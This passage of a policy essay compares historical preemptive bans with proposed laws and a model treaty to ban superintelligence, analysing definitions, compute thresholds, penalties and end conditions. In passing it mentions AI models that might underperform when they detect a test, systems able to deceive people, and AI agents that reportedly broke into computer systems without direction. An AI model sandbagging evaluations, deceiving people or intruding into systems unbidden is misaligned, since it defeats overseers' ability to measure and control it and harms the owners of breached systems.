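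*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker over the last night. Delegates began with a protocol, then tried an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning they were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions. Some negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function.

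Strong demand is only part of the explanation, because the CCW also works by consensus, which lets one government block what most others want. The laser protocol went through the same process, but by then the Pentagon had switched from opposing a ban to supporting one. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate elsewhere, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties.

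Even countries that accept such a ban may leave when they want the weapon again. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes the 2025 withdrawals from the mine and cluster munition treaties as unprecedented. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave the mine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because the danger of being invaded had made mines more attractive. These bans were not preemptive, since armies had used mines for decades, but the withdrawals show that whether a ban lasts can depend on events outside the technology.

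### Two norms still taking shape

The UN biodiversity convention's 2010 decision on geoengineering is closer to a moratorium than to a ban. It asked governments to allow no climate geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until it had an adequate scientific basis and they had considered the risks. It exempted small, controlled scientific studies. The decision is not binding, and the United States has never joined the convention.

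Opposition has stopped some geoengineering research that the 2010 decision's carve-out would have allowed. In 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation cancelled a test flight for a Harvard team after objections from Sámi leaders and environmental groups, even though the balloon would only have tested equipment and released no particles. But AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* goes too far when it says that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented "even research" on geoengineering. Scientists have studied it in computer models for decades, and in 2025 a British government agency funded small outdoor experiments.

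Demand for geoengineering could rise quickly as the planet warms. An American start-up has already released sulphur dioxide from balloons and sold "cooling credits" to customers, but it released far too little to affect the climate. The decision has not yet been tested by a government that badly wants to cool its own territory.

The call not to create mirror-image bacteria came from people who could eventually have built them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, are made from left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In *Science* in December 2024, 38 scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that the predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to eat it. They thought nobody could make one for at least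 a decade. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that work.

The group wanted to stop research aimed at making mirror bacteria but allow work on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell, so the scientists were giving up little of practical value. Intermediate steps, such as building a mirror ribosome, are harder to judge. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins, would make drug production easier but would also be a step towards a mirror cell, and scientists disagree about whether to build one.

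This is an unusually favourable case for an early ban because the possible harm is enormous, the benefits are small and the experts themselves want to stop. It is not yet evidence that such a ban would last, since nobody is currently able to break it.

### What do surveys of restraint count?

Maas's essay gives evidence against the idea that people always build what they can. He lists technologies that inventors or governments delayed or abandoned, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments also gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered.

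He argues that we underestimate restraint because we remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but forget abandoned projects. People also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He is right that this makes restraint look rarer than it was. But as the invented example showed, forgetting can also make bans look more effective than they were, because the forgotten cases include all the technologies that people gave up without a ban.

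Few of Maas's examples involve a ban. Some projects ended because of cost, others because officials were fighting among themselves. He thinks that moral concerns, treaty commitments or public pressure drove restraint in "a few cases". One of his more surprising examples is the mechanised sawmill. If his account is right, the English neglected it for centuries, longer than most real bans have held back a useful machine, because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed it.

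Causes are easy to get wrong in a survey this broad. Maas writes that treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, but the American programme ended years before anyone signed the treaty. A survey like his is a good place to find cases, but each causal claim needs checking before the case can count as evidence that bans work.

AI Impacts uses a similar collection to argue that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society carries on. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, which are hard to recreate elsewhere, so research that regulators stop in one place often doesn't move to another. Copying is much easier, because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefits. If so, a ban adopted before anyone has made the technology work has an advantage over a later one. He Jiankui's experiment fits this account, because by 2018 other scientists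 had invented the tool and he only had to use it.

Most of the global pauses that AI Impacts considers have lasted about fifty years. That is encouraging for a ban meant to last a generation or two, but it is weak evidence about whether a permanent ban would hold.

### Did anyone want the banned things?

Sceptics argue more simply that early bans last because there was little demand for what they prohibited. The cases of the balloon ban and autonomous weapons support this explanation, but it fits some of the other cases less well.

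This explanation fits weather warfare well, since even the American generals who opposed any limits thought they could accept a ban on large effects. It also fits cloning, because hardly anyone with the skills has wanted to clone a baby, even where doing so is legal.

Blinding lasers are an intermediate case. Manufacturers were advertising them and armies were paying for laser research, so there was some demand. But a rifle does most of what a blinding laser would do, so generals had little reason to oppose a ban.

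Heritable gene editing is the hardest case for the sceptics. He Jiankui broke the rules, and investors have since backed companies interested in heritable editing. But the tools are still unreliable, so no ban has yet had to restrain parents who could buy a safe procedure that gave their child an advantage.

Demand also depends partly on the law. A ban can keep investors away and steer young scientists into other fields, so low demand twenty years later may be a result of the ban. Supporters of early bans could reasonably argue that the best time to prohibit a technology is before it has customers, factories and lobbyists. But demand may grow out of work the ban doesn't cover. The balloon ban could not keep demand for bombing low, because engineers were improving aircraft for other reasons.

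People sometimes hold back from things they do want. In 1973 American officials expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. AI Impacts blames regulations that made new plants uneconomical. Slower growth in electricity use and high interest rates probably also contributed, and utilities could burn coal or gas instead. This was gradual regulation of a working industry, so it doesn't show that a preemptive ban would have the same effect.

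The treaty banning biological weapons shows how a ban can fail. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty had no inspectors, so it did very little to restrain a powerful government that wanted the weapons.

### What the lasting bans have in common

The table compares the three main cases with blinding lasers.

| | Weather warfare | Reproductive cloning | Heritable gene editing | Blinding lasers |
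|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science at adoption** | Rainmaking used but unproven; larger effects mostly theoretical | Had worked in sheep; untried in people | No precise tool when the first bans were adopted | Weapons already advertised for sale |
| **Demand** | Low once results disappointed | Very low | Small for preventing disease; perhaps large for enhancement | Some, but not strong |
| **Substitutes** | Conventional weapons | Fertility treatment; donated eggs or sperm | Embryo screening for most couples | Guns; lasers that dazzle temporarily |
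| **Scope** | Hostile use with large effects | Starting a pregnancy; all human cloning in some countries | Starting a pregnancy; also embryo research in some countries | Use and transfer of lasers designed to blind permanently |
| **Carve-outs** | Peaceful use; military research | Animal cloning; research cloning in some countries | Treatment of existing patients; embryo research in some countries | Rangefinding, targeting and accidental blinding |
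| **Verification** | No routine inspections; complaints to the Security Council | Oversight of clinics, varying by country | Oversight of clinics, varying by country | No inspections |
| **Known breaches** | No formal complaint | No confirmed birth | Three children born in China | None known by 2015 |
| **Effect on research** | Little sign of harm | Little from narrow bans; wider ones stopped lawful work | Little visible harm to basic research, but US patients lost access to mitochondrial donation | One US programme cancelled; other laser work continued |

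The availability of substitutes may be the most important condition. In each case, most people who might have wanted the banned thing could get something close to it another way. Reprogrammed cells did more to calm the dispute over research cloning than any vote in Congress. This condition is more useful to legislators than low demand alone, because governments can sometimes help create a substitute.

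Successful bans also left alone the related activities that people valued most. Farmers could seed clouds, biologists could clone animals, doctors could edit the cells of existing patients and armies could use lasers for aiming. Bans did more harm where legislators failed to protect such an activity, as with mitochondrial donation in the United States. A dispute over an exemption can also prevent a ban altogether, as happened when Congress could not agree on research cloning.

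In all four cases the core prohibition applies to a late and fairly definite step, such as using a weapon or starting a pregnancy. This makes the ban easier to explain and less harmful to science. It also lets people get very close to the banned capability without breaking the law, as biologists did when they made cloned human embryos. Such a ban has to hold at the last step because it does little to slow the earlier ones.

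Wording that still applies when the method changes helps a ban last. Europe's rule on gene editing had such wording, but Britain's prohibition on nuclear replacement did not. Wording can also be too broad. Negotiators could define environmental warfare by its purpose and effects, but nobody could say what the Soviet Union's proposed 1975 treaty on all future weapons would cover.

Inspections don't explain which of these bans lasted, because the treaties on weather warfare and blinding lasers provide for almost none. A ban can last without inspections while nobody has much reason to cheat, but the Soviet germ programme suggests that it may not once someone does. Penalties seem to matter more when a small team can break the rule, as He Jiankui's did.

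These are reasonable guesses, but four cases can't establish them. Even if each of the table's eight rows could take only two values, there would be 256 possible combinations, and four cases can cover at most four. Substitutes, weak demand and generous carve-outs also tend to occur together, so we can't tell how well a ban would last with only one of them. The cases aren't independent either, since the Council of Europe's ban on cloning is an addition to the same convention that bans heritable editing.

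The four bans are not a random sample, because they are well known partly for having lasted, and one of them has been broken. Even in a random sample, all four would hold one time in sixteen if early bans succeeded only half the time. The bans that have held may also fail later. The ban on bombing from balloons would have looked like a success in 1904, five years after governments agreed to it.

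## How do you write a ban on AI that does not exist yet?

Bans on cloned babies prohibit a step that a court can recognise, the transfer of an embryo to a womb. Nobody knows what the equivalent step would be for superintelligence. Developers might reach it in a single training run, or through a series of improvements with no obvious moment at which the system became illegal. A ban still has to specify a point, and four published texts specify different ones.

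The oldest of the four is the Statement on Superintelligence, the call for a prohibition that Hinton and Bengio signed. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, launched it in October 2025. Hardin (2026) gives the one-sentence statement in full, along with a definition of superintelligence, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then wrote a model treaty to show what such a prohibition could look like.

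The two bills are newer and their wording is less settled. Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary of theirs on 3 September 2026, then unveiled the full text on 23 September with a narrower definition than the summary's. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the bill faces "long odds" in a Republican Congress. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three "serious" bills on frontier AI and did not include the ban.

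ControlAI's draft of the British bill has 42 sections, and the text that Parliament considers could differ from it. Some of the draft's cross-references still need correcting. Section 20, for example, sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November, but the government had already publicly opposed a ban.

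| | Statement on Superintelligence | Sanders-Casar bill | ControlAI's draft | Model treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the state | AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks |
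| **What it forbids** | Development | Development and deployment; for now, also work on other advanced AI | Development, deployment and operation; improving certain skills; automating AI research | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify |
| **Mental element** | None given | None given in the sponsors' summary | Intent, or recklessness in the case of development | The training limit depends on a count, not on intent |
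| **Penalties** | None | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Up to life in prison; for companies, fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is greater | Sanctions and visa bans; disruption of forbidden projects |
| **How it ends** | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | The ban is permanent; the pause ends when a new department is staffed and has made rules | No provision for ending | When developers can build superintelligence safely, perhaps after decades |

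### Would the definitions catch AI already on sale?

The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September covered any system able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. That probably included products already on the market, because companies were by then selling models that could write software, translate between dozens of languages and answer hard exam questions in most academic subjects.

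The summary also covered systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. A company that switched off some of a model's abilities before selling it would still break the law if a customer could restore them with a little extra training.

The full text set a higher bar. It covers AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Current models are less likely to meet that test, but whether they do depends on which people they have to beat and how the regulator counts tasks.

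Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks and bans, as a superintelligence, any model that outperforms people at most of them. A model beats the average adult at 85 tasks, the average professional at 55 and the best person in the world at 20, so it is banned if the standard is the average professional. The regulator then decides that the list neglects the judgement involved in nursing, plumbing and childcare, and adds 40 tasks of that kind, all of which the model fails. The same model now beats professionals at 55 of 140 tasks, or 39%, and is legal again.

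The Future of Life Institute's definition settles the first question. It covers only systems that outperform all humans, so our model would be legal on either list. But the definition still relies on the word "most", so a dispute over which tasks to list could decide the case.

ControlAI's definition covers a system if it could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the state's authorities, including the police. This is closer to what people fear than a comparison between machines and people, and it excludes a system that only proves theorems. Most models now on sale probably fall outside the definition, since serious damage to national security is a high bar. But "circumvent" is weaker than "neutralise". A model that helped a gang rob banks without leaving a trail would have circumvented the police, and a court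 would have to decide whether such robberies could seriously damage national security.

Nobody can safely test whether a model meets ControlAI's definition by letting it try to disable an army. Evaluators would have to test parts of the ability, for example by asking the model to break into a copy of a government network or to deceive volunteers playing officials, and then guess how the parts would combine. A model that detected the test might perform below its ability. The test also comes late, because the developer has already built the system being tested.

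The draft partly deals with cheating on tests. Inspectors could demand access to a system, test it without the developer watching and forbid the developer to keep the results, so the developer could not train the system to pass. Someone would still have to decide which test score shows that a system could defeat the state.

The second half of the American definition covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is just as hard to test. The September summary gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example. A successful propaganda campaign could undermine a government, and models have been able to write propaganda for years.

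### Restricting what comes before

Because superintelligence is hard to define, the drafters also restrict things they expect to lead to it. These precursors are skills a model might have, research that might speed up AI development, and the amount of computing power used in training.

ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to list four precursor skills:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
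- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring enough money or credit to pay for infrastructure, staff or services
- designing, making, modifying or buying technology that puts the public or national security at substantial risk

A system counts as having a skill only if it can use that skill "independently", with no more than nominal human involvement. The home secretary could add other skills with Parliament's approval. That would help the law keep up with the technology, but the list could also grow without a new Act.

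Existing systems have at least one of the four skills. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July gained unauthorised access without anyone directing the attack. The draft would not make their existence a crime, because the offence is improving a skill. An improvement counts if an expert evaluator would consider it "a meaningful increase" in what the system can do.

The American bill has a similar list. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call describes as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary treats the ability to modify their own functions as a warning sign. The difference matters because a regulator can investigate a warning sign, whereas a ban would apply as soon as a system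 showed the characteristic. A ban on systems that can deceive humans would cover almost any chatbot, since a model that can bluff at poker or play a liar in a story has that ability.

Restrictions on research instead apply to what people are trying to achieve. ControlAI's draft calls a research goal an "accelerant" if reaching it would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible, and names automated AI research as the first one. The offence covers work meant to let AI systems do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the goals, designs or methods of the research without a person having specified or approved them before each important stage.

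Approval by a person therefore makes the work lawful. Anthropic's reliance on Claude to lead part of its research would not in itself show that the company had broken such a law, because people supervised the work. Its compliance would depend on whether they approved each important stage beforehand or looked at the results afterwards. Under the section on skills, human involvement that is merely "nominal or perfunctory" does not count, but the section on research has no such rule. A company might therefore stay within the law even if an engineer approved every stage without reading anything. Parliament could close this gap by applying the same rule to research.

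### Counting operations

A compute threshold needs no judgement about intelligence or autonomy. Training a model consists of additions and multiplications, and a developer can estimate the total in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 70 billion values on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

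The model treaty would prohibit that training run, because it bans any run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The American pause starts at 10²⁵, so it would not affect the run. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, used 10²⁶ in its definition of advanced AI, according to Congress Docket. The highest limit is a hundred times the treaty's, which suggests that little is known about the scale at which training becomes dangerous.

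Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Some existing models were trained with more computation than the limit allows. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026. The treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones on that scale.

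To support the limit, the treaty would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would pass the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small, hidden cluster could therefore break the rule on approval quite easily, but training a forbidden model would be slow. How well governments could find larger clusters is a matter for verification, which is separate from drafting.

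A fixed limit on computation becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. A legislature could lower the limit every year, but it would then cover more and more ordinary work. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, so their threshold depends on those restrictions to remain useful.

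Training also only partly determines a model's ability. Developers can get better answers by letting a finished model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies of it together, and a limit on training does not cover the computation this uses.

### Who would be guilty?

Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Without this requirement, an AI company could commit a crime by accident and discover it when testing its own system.

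The sponsors' summary of the American bill does not specify what state of mind a violation requires. The penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, which suggests intent, because attempts are normally deliberate. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forcing a company to dissolve.

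ControlAI's draft is much more detailed. A developer commits an offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop a superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, which includes work designed to improve one of the precursor skills. So a developer who meant only to improve one of those skills could be guilty without wanting a superintelligence or believing that one is possible. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would not be a defence.

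A developer could also be guilty through recklessness. Prosecutors would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop a superintelligence, and that the developer ignored that risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. If the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. Failing to take the precautions the home secretary prescribes would establish recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

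Someone who committed an offence by accident would have a defence only if they had not intended to do anything that might amount to one, could not reasonably have known and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft also promises a scheme to encourage people to report accidents without fear of prosecution. Only people who had taken the prescribed precautions could use it, so those who had been careless would have good reason not to report their accidents.

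After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware relevant to the offence and, in most cases, have them destroyed. Losing them might cost a large developer more than the fine.

The model treaty is mainly about states, so its penalties are the usual tools of foreign policy. Countries that refuse to cooperate could face sanctions and visa bans, and the treaty's members could disrupt a project to build superintelligence if other measures failed. Governments would need national laws to punish companies and researchers.

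### A laboratory that looks for software flaws

A fairly ordinary project shows how much the four texts differ. Suppose a laboratory downloads a model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and uses another 10²³ to make it better at finding flaws in software. The laboratory wants to report the flaws to the software's owners so that they can fix them before criminals find them. Assume that each text has legal force where the laboratory works.

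The Statement on Superintelligence would allow this, since a system that is excellent at one task does not outperform people at most of them.

The American ban on superintelligence would not apply either, for the same reason. The pause would not apply because the total of 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations is below the threshold of 10²⁵. If the laboratory started from a leading commercial model instead, it would probably exceed the threshold and have to stop until the new department had made its rules. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, so officials might order the laboratory to remove some of the capabilities it had just added.

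Under ControlAI's draft, the answer depends on how the laboratory trains the model. If the model only reads code and points out suspicious lines for a person to check, it does not gain access to anything, so the laboratory has not set out to improve a precursor skill. The laboratory would still have to take precautions, because the draft requires rules on abilities that are likely to carry over into the four skills, and knowing where the flaws are is a large part of breaking in. If the model became materially better at attacks, a court would presume a substantial risk, and the laboratory would have to show that it had been careful.

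But a model that only flags suspicious lines raises many false alarms. The obvious remedy is to let it attack test copies of the software and reward it when it gets in, because a working attack proves the flaw is real. That training is designed to improve the model's ability to break into computers without help. The laboratory has permission to attack its own copies, but the same ability would work on other people's systems. The laboratory would probably be committing an offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and its defensive purpose would be no excuse. Having a person supervise every attack would not help much, since the draft covers what the system could do independently, not how the laboratory uses it.

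The treaty would probably prohibit the project whatever the model was learning. Its limit applies to total training, and the downloaded model had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. If officials counted only the laboratory's new training, the figure would be 10²³, and the laboratory could go ahead with approval and monitoring.

None of these answers depends on whether the laboratory is anywhere near building a superintelligence.

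### Kaplan's objection

That is more or less what Kaplan complains about when he argues that no test can separate research towards superintelligence from other research.

The drafters can answer that precursors and thresholds provide a test. An inspector can count computing operations without a theory of intelligence, and an evaluator can measure whether a model has become better at breaking into computers. Laws often rely on such stand-ins. Britain limits embryo research to the first fourteen days. Nothing that happens on the fourteenth day settles an embryo's moral status, but the limit works because days are easy to count.

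I think this answers half of Kaplan's objection.

The fourteen-day limit on embryo research shows that a legislature can draw a clear line, but that the line can be in the wrong place. The limit did not restrict scientists at first, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. The proposed AI treaty's limit is below the scale of models that companies released in 2025, so it would restrict developers from the first day.

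The treaty would leave existing models in use, and Roll Call reports that Casar said his bill would not pause all AI. So Kaplan also goes too far when he predicts that an effective ban would take today's systems off the market. But each of the three substitutes restricts people who have no interest in superintelligence.

A ban based on skills hinders work in which the dangerous ability is also the useful one. Security research is the clearest case, but ControlAI's fourth skill also covers vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm. A company whose AI designed delivery drones with little human help might have to argue over whether the chance of a drone falling on someone is a substantial risk to public safety. The draft requires the home secretary to explain to Parliament why the precautions go no further than the threat requires, and to review that explanation at least every six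 months. This might keep the rules on precautions reasonable, but it does not narrow the main offence.

The restriction on research applies to models of any size. Suppose a university team lets a program choose the structure of a small model that reads X-rays. The program tries thousands of designs, and nobody approves each one beforehand. On a literal reading, this is an AI system designing another AI system with material autonomy, and the maximum penalty is again life imprisonment. A prosecutor would be unlikely to bring the case, but a cautious university lawyer might still tell the team to stop. An exemption for small models would solve this problem at little risk.

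A compute threshold would not restrict the X-ray team, but it applies regardless of purpose. A large model for translation or drug discovery would be as illegal as one designed to automate AI research. Scher and colleagues propose adding limits on algorithms, which brings back the difficulty of telling one kind of research from another. They describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted but expect the list might grow. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk exposing sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments.

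In the earlier model, a lower threshold or a longer list of skills raises both e, the share of harm prevented, and C, the collateral cost. Drafters can sometimes lower C without lowering e much, as with the X-ray team. This is harder with the software laboratory, because the training that makes its model useful to defenders would also make it useful to attackers.

### When would the bans end?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. These conditions are a minimum, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met.

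The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions had been met. Scientists at the 2015 summit on gene editing didn't specify this either when they asked for "broad societal consensus". Polls can measure public support. In one that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. A later poll could show whether people had changed their minds, but a legislature would have to decide how large a majority counted as strong support. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because researchers who think superintelligence is impossible may have no opinion on how to build it safely.

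The American pause has a more definite end. It would stop once the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, after which companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Both conditions depend on politicians rather than on evidence about AI. Congress could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department, and a president could end it early by hiring quickly and writing weak rules. The ban on superintelligence would continue until Congress repealed it.

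ControlAI's draft has no sunset clause and no conditions for lifting the ban. The only restrictions with a time limit are the home secretary's orders to particular developers. An emergency direction, for example, could halt work on a model whose capabilities were approaching a dangerous level, even if the developer had not broken any rules. It would last for up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it only after reviewing the evidence and giving Parliament reasons.

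Scher and colleagues think researchers could take decades to solve the critical problems of aligning AI with human aims, and they would keep their treaty in force until that happened. Governments could change the treaty's thresholds in the meantime. But the treaty's supporters and critics disagree about how hard alignment is, and they would probably disagree about whether anyone had solved it.

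## Does frontier AI resemble the technologies that were banned?

The model treaty's restrictions might have to stay in force for decades. The early bans that lasted that long mostly prohibited things that few people wanted or that most could get some other way, and they allowed the most valued related work to continue. Frontier AI fits that pattern badly, but unlike cloning and gene editing, it depends on machinery that is scarce and hard to hide.

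| Feature | Earlier bans | Frontier AI | Is AI easier or harder to restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Low for weather weapons and cloned babies; perhaps large for enhanced ones | Over a billion users and very large investment | Harder |
| Substitutes | Ordinary weapons, fertility treatment, embryo screening | Today's models for most users; nothing for a government that wants to outdo its rivals | Mixed |
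| Separability | A late, definite step, such as starting a pregnancy | Each better general model may be a step towards superintelligence | Harder |
| Capable actors | Many clinics and laboratories, in the biological cases | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Easier |
| Pace | Usually years between breakthroughs | Months between leading models | Harder |
| Military value | Small | Large | Harder |
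| Physical inputs | Aircraft and silver iodide, or ordinary laboratory supplies | Specialised chips and a great deal of electricity | Easier |
| Damage from one breach | Three edited children so far | Possibly worldwide | Harder |

### Who would miss it?

More than a billion people use AI, and investors have much more at stake in it than in human cloning or gene editing. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan knew of nobody who expected to make a fortune by cloning humans. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a "total addressable market" of $30 trillion, the revenue it could in theory compete for. That figure is a sales pitch, but even a small fraction of it would give investors far more reason to fight a ban than the people who put $30 million into the gene-editing company Preventive had.

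People can want AI without wanting superintelligence. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters would lose little if models stopped improving, but a patient might lose a great deal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, today's models are a poor substitute for better ones. The most determined opponents of a ban would probably be the companies and shareholders who have already paid for the next generation of models. They are far fewer than the users, but much better organised.

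Supporters of a ban say that ordinary AI could continue. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour explain that ControlAI opposes a ban on new American data centres because it would not directly address the danger, which they think comes mainly from superintelligence. The model treaty explicitly protects AI built for a particular purpose, such as driving a car. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake*, Castro (2025) replies that prohibiting advanced AI would halt scientific progress, and points to discoveries in medicine and materials science.

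A ban could spare most existing AI, but sparing future systems would be harder. Legislators could exempt animal cloning because a cloned sheep can't be developed further into a cloned human. An AI company's next general-purpose model, however, may be both a better product and a step towards superintelligence. Under the treaty, a hospital could keep the program that reads its X-rays, but a drug company waiting for a more capable general model might never get it.

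### A few companies, for now

Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, whereas by 2018 almost any molecular biology laboratory could order what it needed to edit an embryo. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. So an agreement could begin with two governments, while the cloning talks that broke down involved 191.

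The small number matters because a single breach may be enough to make a ban on superintelligence fail. He Jiankui's experiment weakened the ban on heritable editing but did not end it. If one developer secretly built a superintelligence that nobody could control, the compliance of all the others would hardly matter.

Suppose 20 organisations could each build a banned AI system, and each has a 1% chance of doing so secretly in any year. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so in ten years is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With five organisations it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The 1% is invented, but the comparison shows how much more likely a ban is to hold when few organisations are able to break it. Limiting the number of users is harder than limiting the number of developers, because anyone can copy a model that a company has released for download, and running a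 model takes far fewer chips than training it.

Time is also short. The weather warfare treaty came into force six years after Pell's first resolution on the subject. If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after six years of talks a training run at the agreed limit would match one that needed 3⁶, or 729, times as much computation when the talks began.

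Governments can act faster when they already have the powers they need. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI founder Andrea Miotti (2026) recounts how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5. The company had to disable both. No official could have disabled CRISPR that way. The order worked because customers accessed the models through Anthropic, and it would have been much less effective against a model that people had already downloaded.

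### What Washington and Beijing want

In 1974 even the American generals who wanted no limits on weather warfare conceded that they would lose little from a ban on its larger effects. Their successors would probably not say that about AI. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and rainmaking never produced a comparable result.

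President Trump regards AI as a contest. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on 13 September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for warnings about things that "won't happen". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted guardrails, provided they did not make the country lose its lead over China.

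Nine days later Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and rejected global control of the technology. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) credits the quotation to Fox News because no official transcript was available at the time. Trump used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

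His slogan is therefore not a considered defence of building the systems that Sanders and Casar want to outlaw, but it does make a ban harder to explain. A voter who hears that Congress may prohibit super intelligence could reasonably think the ban covers chatbots.

China's public position is more cautious in tone. At a summit in Washington that week, Xi Jinping said that AI must remain "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Supporters of a ban would find that this expresses their aim well, but it doesn't commit China to stopping anything, because a government that expects to control a superintelligence could say the same while building one.

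The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their rivalry makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

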